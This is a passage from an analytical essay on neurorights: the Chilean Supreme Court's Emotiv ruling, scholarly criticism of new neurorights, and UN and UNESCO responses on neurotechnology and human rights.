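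The Supreme Court gave two main reasons for its decision, the first of which concerned consent. Agreeing to terms of service as a customer is different from volunteering as a research subject, and Emotiv had kept Girardi's data for research without asking his permission for that specific purpose. The Court held that anonymising the data did not remove the need to ask, as Do, Badillo and colleagues explain in *Privacy and the Rise of “Neurorights” in Latin America*.

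The second issue was official review. Chile's health authority told the Court that it had never evaluated the Insight, and the customs service could find no customs certificate for it. The Court considered that technology dealing with brain activity, once a matter for medicine, needed scrutiny before companies sold it to the public. It cited the amended Article 19 and international texts, including UNESCO's 1999 declaration on science.

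The Court found violations of the constitutional rights to physical and psychological integrity (number 1) and to privacy (number 4). According to ArentFox Schiff's *Neural Rights*, the Court ordered the public health institute and the customs service to make sure the headset and the use of its data complied with the law, and ordered Emotiv to delete all the data it held on Girardi. Yuste told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that the ruling was "of extreme historical importance".

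The order for official review had much less effect. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* reports that in 2024 the health authority concluded that the Insight did not fall within the ordinary rules on medical devices. The Court should have expected this, because no statute provided for the check it had ordered. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues point out that Chile's health code did not require a product of this kind to have medical authorisation or registration.

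### Whether the amendment decided the case

Spichak reports that two Chilean law professors, Pablo Contreras and Danielle Zaror Miralles, argue that the amendment was irrelevant to the result because existing data protection law already required deletion. They have a strong case. The 1999 law gave people a right to cancel their data. The constitution already protected psychological integrity and privacy and, since 2018, had expressly covered personal data. Chilean law had required consent for research on human beings since 2006. The amended constitution was also already in force when the Court of Appeals rejected the claim, so the new paragraph didn't determine the outcome.

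The best counterargument starts from Emotiv's point about anonymity. If nobody could trace the research data to Girardi, the 1999 law did not apply to that data. The amendment calls for protecting information from brain activity whether or not it identifies anyone, so it could in theory have protected the data.

But the gap may not have existed. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues believe Emotiv had only pseudonymised the data, meaning it had replaced direct identifiers but people could still be reidentified, and they fault the company for not explaining how it would prevent this. An order to delete one man's recordings also makes little sense if the data were anonymous, because the company could not tell which recordings were his. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues add that the Court could simply have interpreted the 1999 law to treat neural data as sensitive.

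Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues still see a use for the amendment. They suggest that if data protection law had not helped Girardi, his lawyers could have relied on the protection of neural activity as a broad principle of interpretation. This is plausible, but data protection law did help him in the case the Court decided.

Contreras and Zaror Miralles are probably right about the deletion order, but the amendment probably mattered more to the order for official review, because data protection law did not require a health check before sale. The amendment also gave Girardi a reason to sue, since he had proposed it and the case was an obvious way to show that it worked. Chilean judgments generally bind only the parties, so the deletion order did not help Emotiv's other customers.

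### What the critics predicted and what has happened

In 2020 and 2021, well before the ruling, Alejandra Zúñiga-Fajuri and other Chilean lawyers had objected that the constitution's rights to life, integrity, privacy, data protection and health were broad enough to cover everything the senators wanted to protect.

Zaror Miralles and colleagues agreed, and added that the terms "brain activity" and "brain information" had no settled meaning in Chilean law, so judges would have little to guide them. They also feared that courts might treat neurorights as separate from older rights and ignore the case law and treaties attached to those older rights, which would weaken protection. This has not happened so far. In the Emotiv case, the Supreme Court applied the new paragraph alongside the old rights and cited international texts freely.

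They criticized the senators' first draft more sharply. It expressly allowed a statute to limit the right to integrity, which would have made a law permitting unwanted interference harder to challenge than before. Congress dropped that wording, so the rewriting improved the amendment somewhat on this point.

Yuste told Spichak that some of the criticism was "poorly informed" and that some critics might receive industry funding. The experts Spichak interviewed said they had received no money from neurotechnology companies. Cornejo-Plaza (2023), in *Chilean neurorights legislation and its relevance for mental health*, better answers the complaint that scientists had done the work of lawyers. She points out that constitutional scholars took part in the discussions, and says that she was invited because she dissented. The Senate's records support her account for 2021, when a professor of constitutional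 law attended the committee, though Huenchumilla's request suggests that such expertise was missing earlier.

The medical objections are more serious because the reform might harm patients. Joseph Fins, a physician and co-author of the 2017 *Nature* paper that inspired the Chilean reform, criticised it in 2022 for relying on negative rights, which protect people from interference. A patient who cannot speak after a severe brain injury may instead need a positive right of access to an implant and to the research that produces one. Fins, who called the reforms "vague and premature", wanted neurorights to balance both kinds of right and to expand people's capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do.

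The charge of vagueness is fair. The point about negative rights applies better to the senators' first draft and the companion bill, which would both forbid interference without consent. The enacted paragraph contains no such ban. Its first sentence might even support a claim that technology should help patients, but is much too general to entitle anyone to treatment.

Sergio Ruiz, Paulina Ramos-Vergara and colleagues based their warning on Chile's experience with a 2012 patients' rights law, which barred people with mental or intellectual disabilities from research if they could not express their wishes. In *Efectos negativos en la investigación y el quehacer médico en Chile* (2021), they concluded that the law, though meant to protect these people, had done enormous and possibly irreversible damage to Chilean research on conditions such as neuropsychiatric diseases. They feared that the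 neurorights bill would repeat the mistake.

Cornejo-Plaza replies that the 2012 law is the real obstacle and that medical research falls under health legislation rather than neurorights. Congress relaxed the law's ban in 2021, and researchers may now include adults who cannot consent if the condition that prevents consent is a necessary feature of the group under study. The study must also offer participants a potential direct benefit at minimal risk, and an ethics committee and a regional health official must approve it.

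Her reply applies to the amendment but not to the companion bill. As filed, the bill required consent even in medical settings, and according to *Neuroderecho analisis de la ley no 21383* it would amend both the patients' rights law and the law on human research. A strict version of the bill could block the same patients again.

The damage that Ruiz and colleagues say has already occurred came from the 2012 law. Harm to patients from neurorights legislation is still a prediction, and while the bill is stalled, no new consent rule can stop a trial or delay treatment. There is better evidence for a smaller problem, which is that the provision has altered the work of the health authorities and caused legal confusion. J. Carlos Lara Gálvez, director of the digital rights group Derechos Digitales, told Spichak of concerns about both effects. The Supreme Court's order to review a headset that fell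 outside the medical-device rules is a good example.

Fins also advised other jurisdictions not to adopt the Chilean reforms, but the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul added mental integrity to its constitution in December 2023, and the Argentine province of Misiones has passed a short law protecting neural activity and data. National measures have moved more slowly. Moreira and Vilaça (2026), in *Neurorights*, found that Brazil's proposals were still before Congress in April 2026. They called Mexico's debate, which includes a proposed amendment with Chile's wording, "still embryonic". In Costa Rica, the February 2026 committee text of a neurorights bill, *Expediente N.° 24.419* (2026), would go further than Chile by banning any commercial transaction in data measured from a person's brain activity.

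## Whether new rights are needed

Girardi could probably have had his recordings deleted under older Chilean law. Yuste and his colleagues at the Neurorights Foundation see larger gaps in international law and in how companies treat their customers, and they have published a study of each.

### Seven treaties and thirty companies

*International Human Rights Protection Gaps in the Age of Neurotechnology* (Genser, Herrmann and Yuste, 2022) examines how far seven UN treaties protect the five neurorights. The treaties are the two covenants, on civil and political rights and on economic, social and cultural rights, and the conventions on torture, disability, racial discrimination, discrimination against women and the rights of the child. The paper also considers the general comments, rulings and expert reports that interpret them. It sorts the treaties' articles into three groups: those that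 arguably protect people already, those that could do so with further interpretation, and those that offer too little protection.

They concluded that the treaties are "ill-equipped to protect neurorights". They found that the treaties protect agency best, followed by protection from bias, and identity least. The general comment on Article 18 of the Covenant, for instance, never defines "conscience", and neither the treaties nor the comments on them indicate what kind of information would seriously disrupt a person's sense of self.

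Their most worrying example is a police interrogation. Under the torture convention, an act is torture only if it causes severe pain or suffering, though the convention also bans lesser cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. Officers who forced an implant on a suspect to get a confession would be committing torture, but using a painless headset might not be torture or even degrading treatment.

However, other law sometimes covers what one treaty leaves out. Article 14 of the Covenant forbids the state to make defendants testify against themselves. According to the UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's *Impact, opportunities and challenges of neurotechnology* (2024), using brain-reading techniques on detainees is clearly a form of pressure that this rule prohibits. India's Supreme Court similarly held in 2010 that compulsory brain-wave tests breach the constitutional protection against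 self-incrimination, according to Inside BCI (2026). American courts might decide differently because they give less protection to physical evidence, so an authoritative reading of Article 14 would still help.

Elsewhere, Genser and colleagues tend to treat a treaty's failure to mention neurotechnology as a gap in protection. They conclude that no article of the convention on discrimination against women currently protects neurorights, because neither the convention nor its general recommendations mention neurotechnology. By that standard, hardly any treaty would protect anyone against a new device. Their high rating for agency is also doubtful, because they read Article 1 of the Covenant as giving individuals a right to self-determination that it gives only to peoples.

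In the same study they consider mental privacy an absolute right, a position missing from the Foundation's list, and would treat any state interference without consent as cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. Farahany considers it a relative right, which is easier to defend. On a literal reading of the Foundation's version, a doctor at a public hospital who ran an EEG on an unconscious patient might violate the ban on degrading treatment.

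To address the gaps they found, Genser and colleagues wanted the bodies that monitor existing treaties to write or revise general comments, and suggested a non-binding declaration by the UN General Assembly. States could consider a new treaty later if these measures proved insufficient.

*Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024) compares international data protection standards with the privacy policies and user agreements of 30 companies whose neurotechnology anyone could buy online. The researchers also wrote to the companies, and 11 replied. They found that 29 of the 30 appeared to have access to customers' neural data without meaningful limits. Only 13 mentioned neural data explicitly, and eight had no published policy that covered the device. Sixteen let customers withdraw consent, 14 let them have data deleted and six mentioned encryption.

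The evidence that companies sell data is thinner than press reports suggest. Two companies implied that they sold data, four stated that they didn't, and 24 did not mention the subject. Genser and colleagues assume that companies that don't mention selling data may do it. They make the same assumption about sharing data with third parties. Twenty companies reserved the right to share it, nine were unclear and one ruled it out. This is a sensible way to read a contract, but it is not evidence that companies are selling or sharing brain recordings, and Genser and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only documents.

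This mostly shows that governments have failed to regulate, rather than that people lack a right. Genser and colleagues noticed that many companies gave customers rights only in certain places, such as the European Union. The human right to privacy is the same in Ohio as in Ireland, but the legislation differs. Davis Wright Tremaine's *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026) explains that US federal law covers neural data only through a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. That ban does not require a company to publish a privacy policy or to let customers see, correct or delete their data.

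A new right in the Covenant would not change this by itself. The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 but declared that people could not rely on it directly in American courts. Under the 1988 general comment on Article 17, states are already supposed to regulate by law the personal information that private bodies hold. Chile's Congress has not passed its statute in five years, despite the pressure that supporters might expect a named right to put on legislators.

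### Bublitz's case against the five

In *Novel Neurorights* (2022), Christoph Bublitz, a legal scholar at the University of Hamburg, called for the lobbying to stop altogether. He was answering a claim then on the campaign's website that the drafters of the 1948 Universal Declaration could scarcely have imagined neurotechnology, and that the Declaration therefore has no provisions to deal with it. Bublitz accepts the first point but rejects the second. Legislators write rights in abstract terms so that they will cover cases nobody foresaw, and courts and treaty bodies keep extending them. The Indian ruling illustrates this.

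He also complained that the campaigners had never systematically reviewed the law they called inadequate. This was fair when his article appeared in February 2022, but the treaty study published three months later addressed part of it.

His second objection is rights inflation. Human rights can override the decisions of elected majorities, so every group has a reason to present its cause as a human right. Bublitz fears that if too many groups succeed, governments will stop giving any of these rights priority. He adds that new rights have drawbacks, since strict limits on neural data could obstruct research and strong mental privacy could keep evidence from a court. He therefore puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a right.

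Adding new rights has real drawbacks, but rights inflation is hard to demonstrate, and Bublitz gives no example of an old right that lost force because states adopted a new one. He acknowledges that he could be wrong, recalling that Jeremy Bentham dismissed the French Revolution's rights of man as nonsense and that they became the foundation of the present human rights system.

Bublitz's third charge is neuroexceptionalism, the assumption that brain-related matters need their own rules. He asks what separates neural data from search histories, bank records or phone location data. If there is a difference, the campaigners have to say what it is. Otherwise, legislators can add neural data to an existing list of sensitive data, such as the one in the EU's data protection regulation.

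Yuste's remark that some of his critics were poorly informed does not answer this. He and his co-authors gave a proper answer in the company study, arguing that the brain generates all mental activity and that brain data are unlike any other because they reflect mental processing. But a diary also reflects mental processing, and anyone can read it, whereas interpreting a headband recording requires a classifier that is often wrong.

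Yuste has a stronger case with devices that alter the brain. A stimulator can change how people feel or act without giving them anything to see, hear or think over, which an advertisement cannot do. But drugs can do this too, and Bublitz points out that three international treaties already deal with them.

### Alston's test for new human rights

In 1984 the international lawyer Philip Alston proposed a form of quality control for new human rights. Bublitz applies five of his criteria. A proposed right should:

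- reflect a fundamentally important value;
- be relevant throughout a world of different value systems;
- be consistent with existing human rights law without merely repeating it;
- be capable of attracting a very high degree of international consensus;
- be precise enough to create identifiable rights and obligations.

Bublitz argues that all five neurorights fail. He finds the right to identity too vague, because "identity" can mean being the same person over time, someone's character or membership of a group. He also wonders whether a rule against blurring the line between person and machine would forbid people from connecting themselves to a computer, in which case it would be a duty and not a right.

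The proposed right to free will fails for a similar reason. The Foundation promised people "ultimate control" over their decisions, but philosophers have argued for centuries about whether anyone has it. Bublitz sees more promise in a right against manipulation, but thinks lawyers would first need a theory of which influences count as manipulation. The newer name, "agency", avoids the metaphysical dispute but still leaves the harder task of developing that theory.

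Mental privacy is the only proposed right he finds precise enough, but he rejects it as redundant because a general right to privacy already implies privacy of the mind, just as it implies privacy of the bedroom. He quotes the 1890 article that launched the modern American right to privacy, which included a person's power to decide how far to communicate "thoughts, sentiments, and emotions".

It is unclear whether the proposed right to fair access to mental augmentation means that everyone must get the technology or that those who get it must be treated equally. The right is also unlikely to win consensus, because cultures disagree about enhancement for respectable reasons. Bublitz considers the proposed right to protection from algorithmic bias too narrow. He asks why people should have a right against biased software but not against biased humans, and would leave the problem to general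 regulation of AI.

These verdicts are mostly persuasive for the wording he assessed. But the criteria are hard to meet together, because moving a right away from existing law makes it less repetitive but also vaguer and more contested. Genser and colleagues inadvertently added evidence against consensus when they remarked in their treaty study that some cultures value privacy and agency more than others.

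Ienca and Andorno anticipated the inflation objection in 2017. They cited Alston's criteria and argued that their four proposed rights met them. Their best support came from genetics, where UNESCO's declarations of 1997 and 2003 adapted privacy and non-discrimination to genetic data. The declarations also recognised a person's right not to know their own genetic information, which was new, and few people would claim that this weakened human rights.

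The precedent shows that a technology can justify a new right, but not that these four rights are justified. Bublitz's point about repetition applies equally to their version of mental privacy, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already protects mental integrity by name. Psychological continuity has a better claim to be new. It is also narrower than the Foundation's right to identity, because it covers only changes that other people impose.

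### Privileges, claims and a tactical risk

The philosopher Stephen Rainey raises a different kind of objection in *Neurorights as Hohfeldian Privileges* (2023). He starts from the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who pointed out in 1913 that lawyers use "right" for several different relations. If Ann has lent Ben £100, she has a claim, because Ben has a duty to repay her. If they both notice a coin on the pavement, each has only a privilege to pick it up. Ann does nothing wrong by taking it, but Ben has no duty to leave it for her.

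Rainey argues that mental integrity and cognitive liberty are privileges. People may think as they like because they have no duty to think otherwise, but this alone doesn't entitle them to anything from others. A human right must impose duties, at least on the state, so he concludes that neither can be a new human right. He would rely instead on the established norms of rational discussion.

This works for the bare freedom to think, but much less well for protection against a device. A rule against stimulating a person's brain without consent puts a duty on everyone else, so it gives that person a claim in Hohfeld's sense. Most human rights combine a freedom with a claim. Freedom of religion, for example, lets people pray and forbids the state to stop them. Rainey's distinction is still useful because it requires campaigners to specify who owes what to whom.

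Susie Alegre, a human rights lawyer who wrote *Freedom to Think* (2022), worries that campaigners who call for new rights concede that the present ones do not apply. A government accused of misusing brain scans could quote the Foundation's own description of the treaties as "ill-equipped". The risk is plausible, though this did not happen in the Emotiv case.

### How much of this touches Farahany

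Several of these objections do not apply to Farahany. She agrees with Bublitz that general rights can cover new threats, and she does not have to concede that privacy and freedom of thought fail to apply. Her category of cognitive biometric data includes heart rate and eye movements, so she is also much less open to the charge of neuroexceptionalism.

Rights inflation is harder for Farahany to avoid. She proposes one new name rather than five, but reinterpreting existing rights can also lengthen the list. Bublitz himself gives access to water as an example of the existential matters that human rights cover. The covenant on economic and social rights doesn't mention water, but the committee that monitors it derived a right to water from other articles in a 2002 general comment. Farahany wants the Human Rights Committee to do much the same for cognitive liberty.

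Critics can also ask what cognitive liberty adds as an umbrella right. If privacy and freedom of thought already protect people against brain-reading and manipulation, cognitive liberty is needed mainly to protect the right to change one's own brain. This part of cognitive liberty has the least legal support. The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee noted in a footnote that international human rights law does not give people a right to alter their minds by the means they choose. A broad version of this right would also conflict with the UN drug treaties, which require states to limit many substances to medical and scientific use.

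Rainey's objection is strongest here too. If Farahany means only that people do no wrong by changing their own brains, she is describing a privilege that a legislature could take away. To make it a human right, she would have to say which laws the state may not pass and whether the state must provide anything. Her umbrella right may still help get judges to read privacy and freedom of thought together. Bublitz accepts that separating a right from the broader one it comes from can be useful, for legal doctrine or as a symbol, but only when there are compelling reasons to do it.

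### What the UN and UNESCO have done

Institutions have so far chosen to reinterpret existing rights. The Advisory Committee, a group of experts that the Human Rights Council consults, set out both sides of the dispute in its 2024 report. It concluded that human rights already provide "an adequate and flexible principle-based framework", but that their scope needs clarifying. It suggested adapting existing rights along four lines: cognitive freedom, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. These are almost word for word the four rights that Ienca and Andorno proposed, rather than the Foundation's five. On enhancement, the Committee thought people with a medical need should come first.

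The Committee asked the treaty bodies for new general comments, with priority for freedom of thought and the integrity of people with disabilities, and asked governments for ordinary legislation. On some points it was stricter than Farahany. It thought employers could hardly ever justify monitoring workers' brains, even for safety, whereas she would let legislators allow monitoring for fatigue.

None of this binds states, and neither does *Neurotechnology and human rights* (2025), a resolution that the UN Human Rights Council adopted without a vote. The Council asked the Committee to draft guidelines, due in early 2027, for "applying the existing human rights framework". The Neurorights Foundation counts the Committee's report among its own achievements and says its aim at the UN is to "clarify and further interpret international law". In practice, the Foundation now campaigns there for a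 reinterpretation of existing law.

Farahany co-chaired the international expert group that wrote the first draft of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which governments then negotiated and adopted in November 2025. The Foundation also submitted comments. UNESCO (2025) describes the Recommendation as based on the UN Charter and international human rights law, so it applies existing rights rather than creating new ones. Its main purpose is to guide national policy and legislation.

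The Recommendation is not a treaty, although Smedley (2025) makes it sound like one by writing that it "entered into force" on 12 November. UN News (2025) calls it non-binding guidance. Under UNESCO's constitution, governments must put a recommendation before their competent authorities within a year and report on what they have done, but they don't have to legislate. It may still have influence. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* notes that UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI partly inspired the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

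The UN Secretary-General's report A/81/351, dated 27 August 2026, is narrower and firmer. António Guterres wrote it at the General Assembly's request, and it covers neurotechnology in police work, courts and prisons. Inside BCI reports that he recommends that states prohibit any compulsory or coercive use there, including brain-based lie detection and devices that claim to read thoughts, intentions or memories. Courts should not admit neural data obtained through torture or in violation of freedom of thought. If a suspect consents to a test, the state should have to prove to the highest standard of evidence that the consent was real. The consent rule matters in India, where some suspects ask for a brain-wave test to try to clear their names.

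Guterres bases these prohibitions on existing rights and asks states to put them into national law. He proposes no new human right, and his recommendations are not binding and have no timetable.

On data, however, he comes close to the Foundation's view of the brain. Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026) reports that he calls neural data "uniquely sensitive", and he wants them to have the highest level of legal protection, with limits on sale and reuse. Farahany criticised this kind of rule in Colorado. Police who inferred a suspect's state of mind from a camera trained on his eyes could argue that such a rule did not apply to them.
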